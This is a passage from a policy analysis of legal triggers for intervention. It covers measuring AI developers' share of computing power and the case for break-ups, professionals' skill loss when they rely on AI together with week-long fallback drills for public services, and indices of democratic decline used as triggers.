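Outsiders can't yet measure these shares well enough to justify a drastic response. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so researchers have to work from electricity use, spending and media reports. Its 90 per cent range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. With the other four at their central estimates, DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 18 to 36 per cent.

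The estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their computing power grew at the same rates from the end of 2025, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in about 16 months.

You and Bye note that Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud platforms differently, which makes revenue harder to measure than it looks. If a customer spends $100 and the platform passes $60 to the developer, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI $60. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* gives two figures for OpenAI's annualised revenue in September, $50 billion and $70 billion. In a $200 billion market, those would be shares of 25 and 35 per cent.

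Compulsory data access would answer many of these questions. Developers, cloud providers and chip makers would have to report chips in use, chips on order, who may use them and for how long. The office could then check the companies' reports against each other. Orders matter because they indicate how each company's share of computing power is likely to change. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing disclosed $895.4 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing.

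There is a reasonable case for an automatic break-up. It would be a much stronger deterrent, and no authority would have to win a six-year lawsuit. An AI company may also be easier to divide than a manufacturer because its model, unlike a factory, can be copied so that both successors have it.

But breaking up an AI company would create a second copy of its model that thieves could target, and somebody would have to divide the research staff and hundreds of billions of dollars of chip contracts. A mistaken break-up would also be hard to undo, so under the cost rule an inquiry can start earlier and on weaker evidence than a break-up can.

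The inquiry may achieve nothing. The draft could reduce this risk by restricting the developer while the inquiry runs, for example by barring it from buying rivals or signing exclusive chip contracts. The authority would also have to propose a remedy after nine months or publish its reasons for proposing none. Such restrictions would make a false alarm more harmful, so they should lapse if the authority misses its deadline, unless a court has allowed the delay. Otherwise the authority could keep them in place indefinitely by never finishing the inquiry.

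The trigger is most likely to fail because a regulator changes the measure. There are six plausible measures, so a regulator that wants to protect the leading developer can switch to a new one and credibly defend the choice. The law could require the statistics office to publish the old and new measures side by side for two years after any change, and to open the inquiry if either crosses its threshold. This would also delay honest revisions, which is a drawback in a field that changes this fast.

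### Would dispersing frontier AI make it more dangerous?

A concentration trigger is based on the assumption that several developers are safer than one, which many people who worry about AI would dispute. More developers may race faster, since each fears that a pause will help the others. There are also more copies of dangerous models to steal. Suppose each developer had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With four developers the yearly risk would be about 8 per cent, and with eight it would be about 15 per cent. If competition made each developer more careless, the risk would rise further.

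This calculation leaves out what a single dominant developer, or the government that controls it, might do. It also barely accounts for misuse by people who don't need a frontier developer's help. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The lag in cyber capabilities is six to seven months. Limiting frontier development to a few developers therefore delays wide access to a given capability by only months, unless governments also restrict open-weight models.

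The objection is still a good reason to choose the remedy carefully. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. An authority could widen availability without creating another frontier developer. It could require the leading company to serve rivals' customers on equal terms, or to help customers move their data, without making it share the model's weights. The law could let the authority order these remedies itself, but require it to get advice from the national AI safety institute before helping a new company train frontier models.

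### How much skill do professionals lose?

A fallback trigger is worth having only if people who rely on AI become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the system arrived and 22.4 per cent in the months afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

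Pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display or recognising a failed instrument. They had mostly lost skills in thinking ahead and noticing problems, which an official also needs when an AI system stops working.

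In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam without it than students who had practised alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers did not have this effect. The students who scored lower had failed to acquire a skill, rather than losing one they already had. For a ministry, this could matter more than skill loss in the long run, because experienced staff retire and their replacements may never have learned to work unaided.

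*The enrichment paradox* builds its mathematical model partly on these three studies. Let H be human capability and D the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. Capability then changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term is learning, which needs practice, so it shrinks as D rises. The second is forgetting, which grows with D. The constants α and β set their speeds, and ε, which is 0.01 in the paper, lets people learn a little even when they have no skill left. In simulations, capability collapses once AI reaches about 85 per cent of human experts' ability, falling from 0.59 at that level to 0.16 at 90 per cent.

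None of the studies observed such a collapse. For each kind of skill, the paper sets the forgetting rate to reproduce a single measured decline, so the close fit doesn't test the model. It also treats a 38 per cent failure rate among pilots as a 38 per cent loss of capability. If the pass mark were 70 and every pilot's score slipped from 72 to 68, all would fail after losing about 6 per cent of their score.

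In a larger test, the paper reports a good fit to mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. But that test uses internet adoption to measure delegation, and other changes over those years also affected schools.

The claim that recovery is nearly impossible depends heavily on ε. With full-time practice, people at H = 0.5 learn at a rate of about 0.255α, while those at H = 0 learn at 0.01α, about 25 times more slowly. But psychologists have known since Ebbinghaus's experiments in the 1880s that people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. The model's assumption is more plausible for an organisation whose experienced staff have all left, because nobody remains to teach the others.

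A law shouldn't use the 85 per cent threshold, because GPT-4 passed it in March 2023 on the paper's benchmark average, before most public bodies had adopted such systems. Measuring whether a particular service can still do its work is slower but much more informative.

### A week without the AI system

In the draft, the audit office picks a service, such as disability benefits processing, and has one of the service's offices work without AI for a week. It then compares the work completed and the errors made with those of a normal week. The test measures fallback capacity as a whole, so an office can fail because its staff have lost their skills, it has too few staff, or nobody kept the paper forms.

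The threshold can come from the backlog that an outage would leave. If the system is down for n working days, staff complete a share c of normal work, and the office later has spare capacity s, also as a share of normal work, clearing the backlog takes

n(1 − c)/s working days.

If a service runs at 70 per cent of normal output during a 20-day outage and has 10 per cent spare capacity afterwards, clearing the backlog would take 60 working days, or about three months. At 90 per cent output, it would take 20 days. A service that people depend on for food or medicine would need a higher threshold than one that issues fishing licences.

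Outages can last much longer than a drill. In May 2021 criminals encrypted much of the Irish health service's computer network. Staff went back to pen and paper, and full recovery took about four months. A one-day drill would be misleading, because staff can get through it by putting off difficult cases. Even a week is a compromise between realism and the harm that delays do to the public. In medicine, where withholding a useful tool could lead to deaths, doctors could be tested on recorded examinations instead.

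EU financial firms already have comparable duties. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, it also needs a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business, and it must test that plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

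European supervisors also designate suppliers as critical, considering how many financial firms depend on them and how hard they would be to replace. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer. Supervisors can inspect these companies and make recommendations. A company then has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't.

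The register is worth copying for public services. It could show that thirty ministries all plan to fall back on the same second supplier, which might not be able to take them all at once. But a bank can satisfy DORA's exit plan requirement by moving from one AI system to another, so the drill is still needed to test whether staff can work without either.

A fallback trigger is most likely to fail because the drill is staged. A manager who sets the date can choose a quiet week, bring back retired staff and clear the difficult cases beforehand. To prevent this, the audit office could randomly select which office to test and in which week, give two days' notice and require the normal staff rota. Counting a missed drill as a failed one would also stop a service from cancelling to avoid a bad result.

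Publishing a failure shows attackers where an outage would hurt most, and shows the supplier that the ministry can't easily leave when the contract comes up for renewal. Under the draft, a service may delay publication for 90 days to repair a security weakness, but not to protect its bargaining position, because a ministry could use that excuse every time. Disclosure may also have no effect, as with Medicare's funding warnings. It is more likely to matter if the legislature must approve a recovery plan before the service can renew its AI contract.

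### When does V-Dem say that a country is autocratising?

For electoral competition, a numerical rule already exists. V-Dem's electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines ratings of elections, freedom of expression, freedom of association and the right to vote. Its researchers identify an episode of autocratisation, a sustained decline in democracy, as follows:

- **Start.** The index falls by at least 0.01 in a year.
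- **Size.** The total fall reaches at least 0.10. Smaller declines don't count as episodes.
- **End.** The index rises by at least 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over several, or five years pass without another fall of 0.01.

V-Dem counted 45 countries in episodes of autocratization at the end of 2024. A trigger that imposed sanctions on a quarter of the world's countries would soon lose support, but one that only required consultation could keep its support even if it applied to that many.

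A decline can continue for years before it meets the rule. Suppose the index falls by 0.03 a year from January 2027. The total decline reaches 0.12 in 2030, and V-Dem publishes that year's data in March 2031. The researchers can then date the episode back to 2027, but the government has already had more than four years, twice as long as Fidesz took to rewrite Hungary's constitution and electoral law.

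Experts also disagree, so V-Dem's statistical model estimates a range for each score. Suppose a country falls from 0.70 to 0.59, and each score has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. A country with no real change would then have about a 6 per cent chance of showing a fall at least this large. Many of the same experts rate both years, so their errors partly cancel and the real chance may be lower. Such evidence can reasonably justify a consultation, but suspending voting rights should require stronger evidence.

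### Little and Meng's objection

The margin of error doesn't cover a mistake that all the experts share. Little and Meng suspected such a mistake when their more objective measures showed little global decline. These measures included election results, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are killed or jailed. Coverage of democratic decline may have made experts stricter, so they now mark down conduct they once overlooked.

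The subtler methods V-Dem's researchers had in mind include biasing the press and the courts in the government's favor while still holding elections that the government sometimes loses. Carl Henrik Knutsen and others at V-Dem also looked for signs that experts had become more pessimistic and found few. V-Dem has experts rate descriptions of imaginary countries to compare their standards, though a change in standards shared by all the experts would be harder to correct for.

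The dispute matters less for a trigger than for claims about the global trend, because a trigger applies to one country at a time and Little and Meng don't question whether particular countries such as Hungary have declined. If stricter experts lowered every country's score by 0.03, a rule that subtracted the median country's fall would remove the effect. A country whose score fell by 0.11 would then count as having fallen by 0.08, below the draft's threshold. But the rule would also subtract a real worldwide decline, so governments that declined together would be less likely to set off the trigger.

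An index alone would most likely trigger a response too late, so the draft adds events that anyone can recognise: postponing a national election, removing or reinterpreting a term limit, barring a leading opposition candidate, or refusing to leave office after losing. It could also include giving the executive sole control of automated police or military forces, which might not affect an index of elections until a ruler used those forces to ignore a result.

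Either the index or a single event is enough to require a meeting. This will produce false alarms. Ukraine, for example, has postponed elections under martial law since Russia's full-scale invasion, for reasons that most other democracies accept. A meeting would carry no penalty and would let its government explain those reasons.

The Organization of American States shows the limits of consultation. Its democratic charter lets any member, or the secretary general, ask for a meeting if a government seriously damages the democratic order. Secretary General Luis Almagro did so over Venezuela in May 2016, and the members met the following month. But Venezuela had enough allies to avoid suspension, and in 2017 it announced that it would leave the organisation. Under the draft, the meeting would happen automatically, but members could still fail to agree on what to do next.

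### The Millennium Challenge scorecard

A stronger design ties funding to the score. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency created by Congress in 2004, publishes a yearly scorecard for poorer countries, using data mostly from outside bodies. Under the rules in force for most of the past decade, a country had to meet the standard on at least 10 of 20 indicators, including control of corruption, to pass. It also had to score more than 17 out of 40 for political rights or more than 25 out of 60 for civil liberties in ratings by the research group Freedom House.

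For many of the other indicators, the standard is the median of countries with similar incomes. A government can therefore fail without getting worse if other countries improve. Countries close to the median can also pass one year and fail the next because of measurement error. Passing makes a country eligible for large grants, but the agency's board still decides which countries receive them.

Some evidence suggests that the prospect of aid led governments to reform. Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc found in 2006 that countries that might qualify improved on about 25 per cent more indicators than comparable countries. Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher found in 2012 that candidate countries did more to control corruption soon after the United States announced the scheme. The effect weakened as governments became less sure when they would get the money and how much. Neither study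 shows that the scorecard stopped an incumbent who was determined not to lose an election.

The agency has acted against incumbents, which the African Union rarely does. In March 2016, after a disputed election in Zanzibar and arrests under a new cybercrime law, its board suspended its partnership with Tanzania, which had been due to receive about $470 million. The board acted on those events rather than waiting for the next scorecard. This supports a trigger that uses both events and an index, although it also shows the board's judgement mattered more than the published score.

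In April 2025 the Trump administration moved to close the agency and end most of its programmes. It later let several continue, including Nepal's, and at the end of that year the agency was still operating, but on a smaller scale. A government that had spent years improving its scores could therefore lose the reward because policy changed in Washington. Judging by Öhler and colleagues' findings, that uncertainty alone would make other governments less willing to reform.
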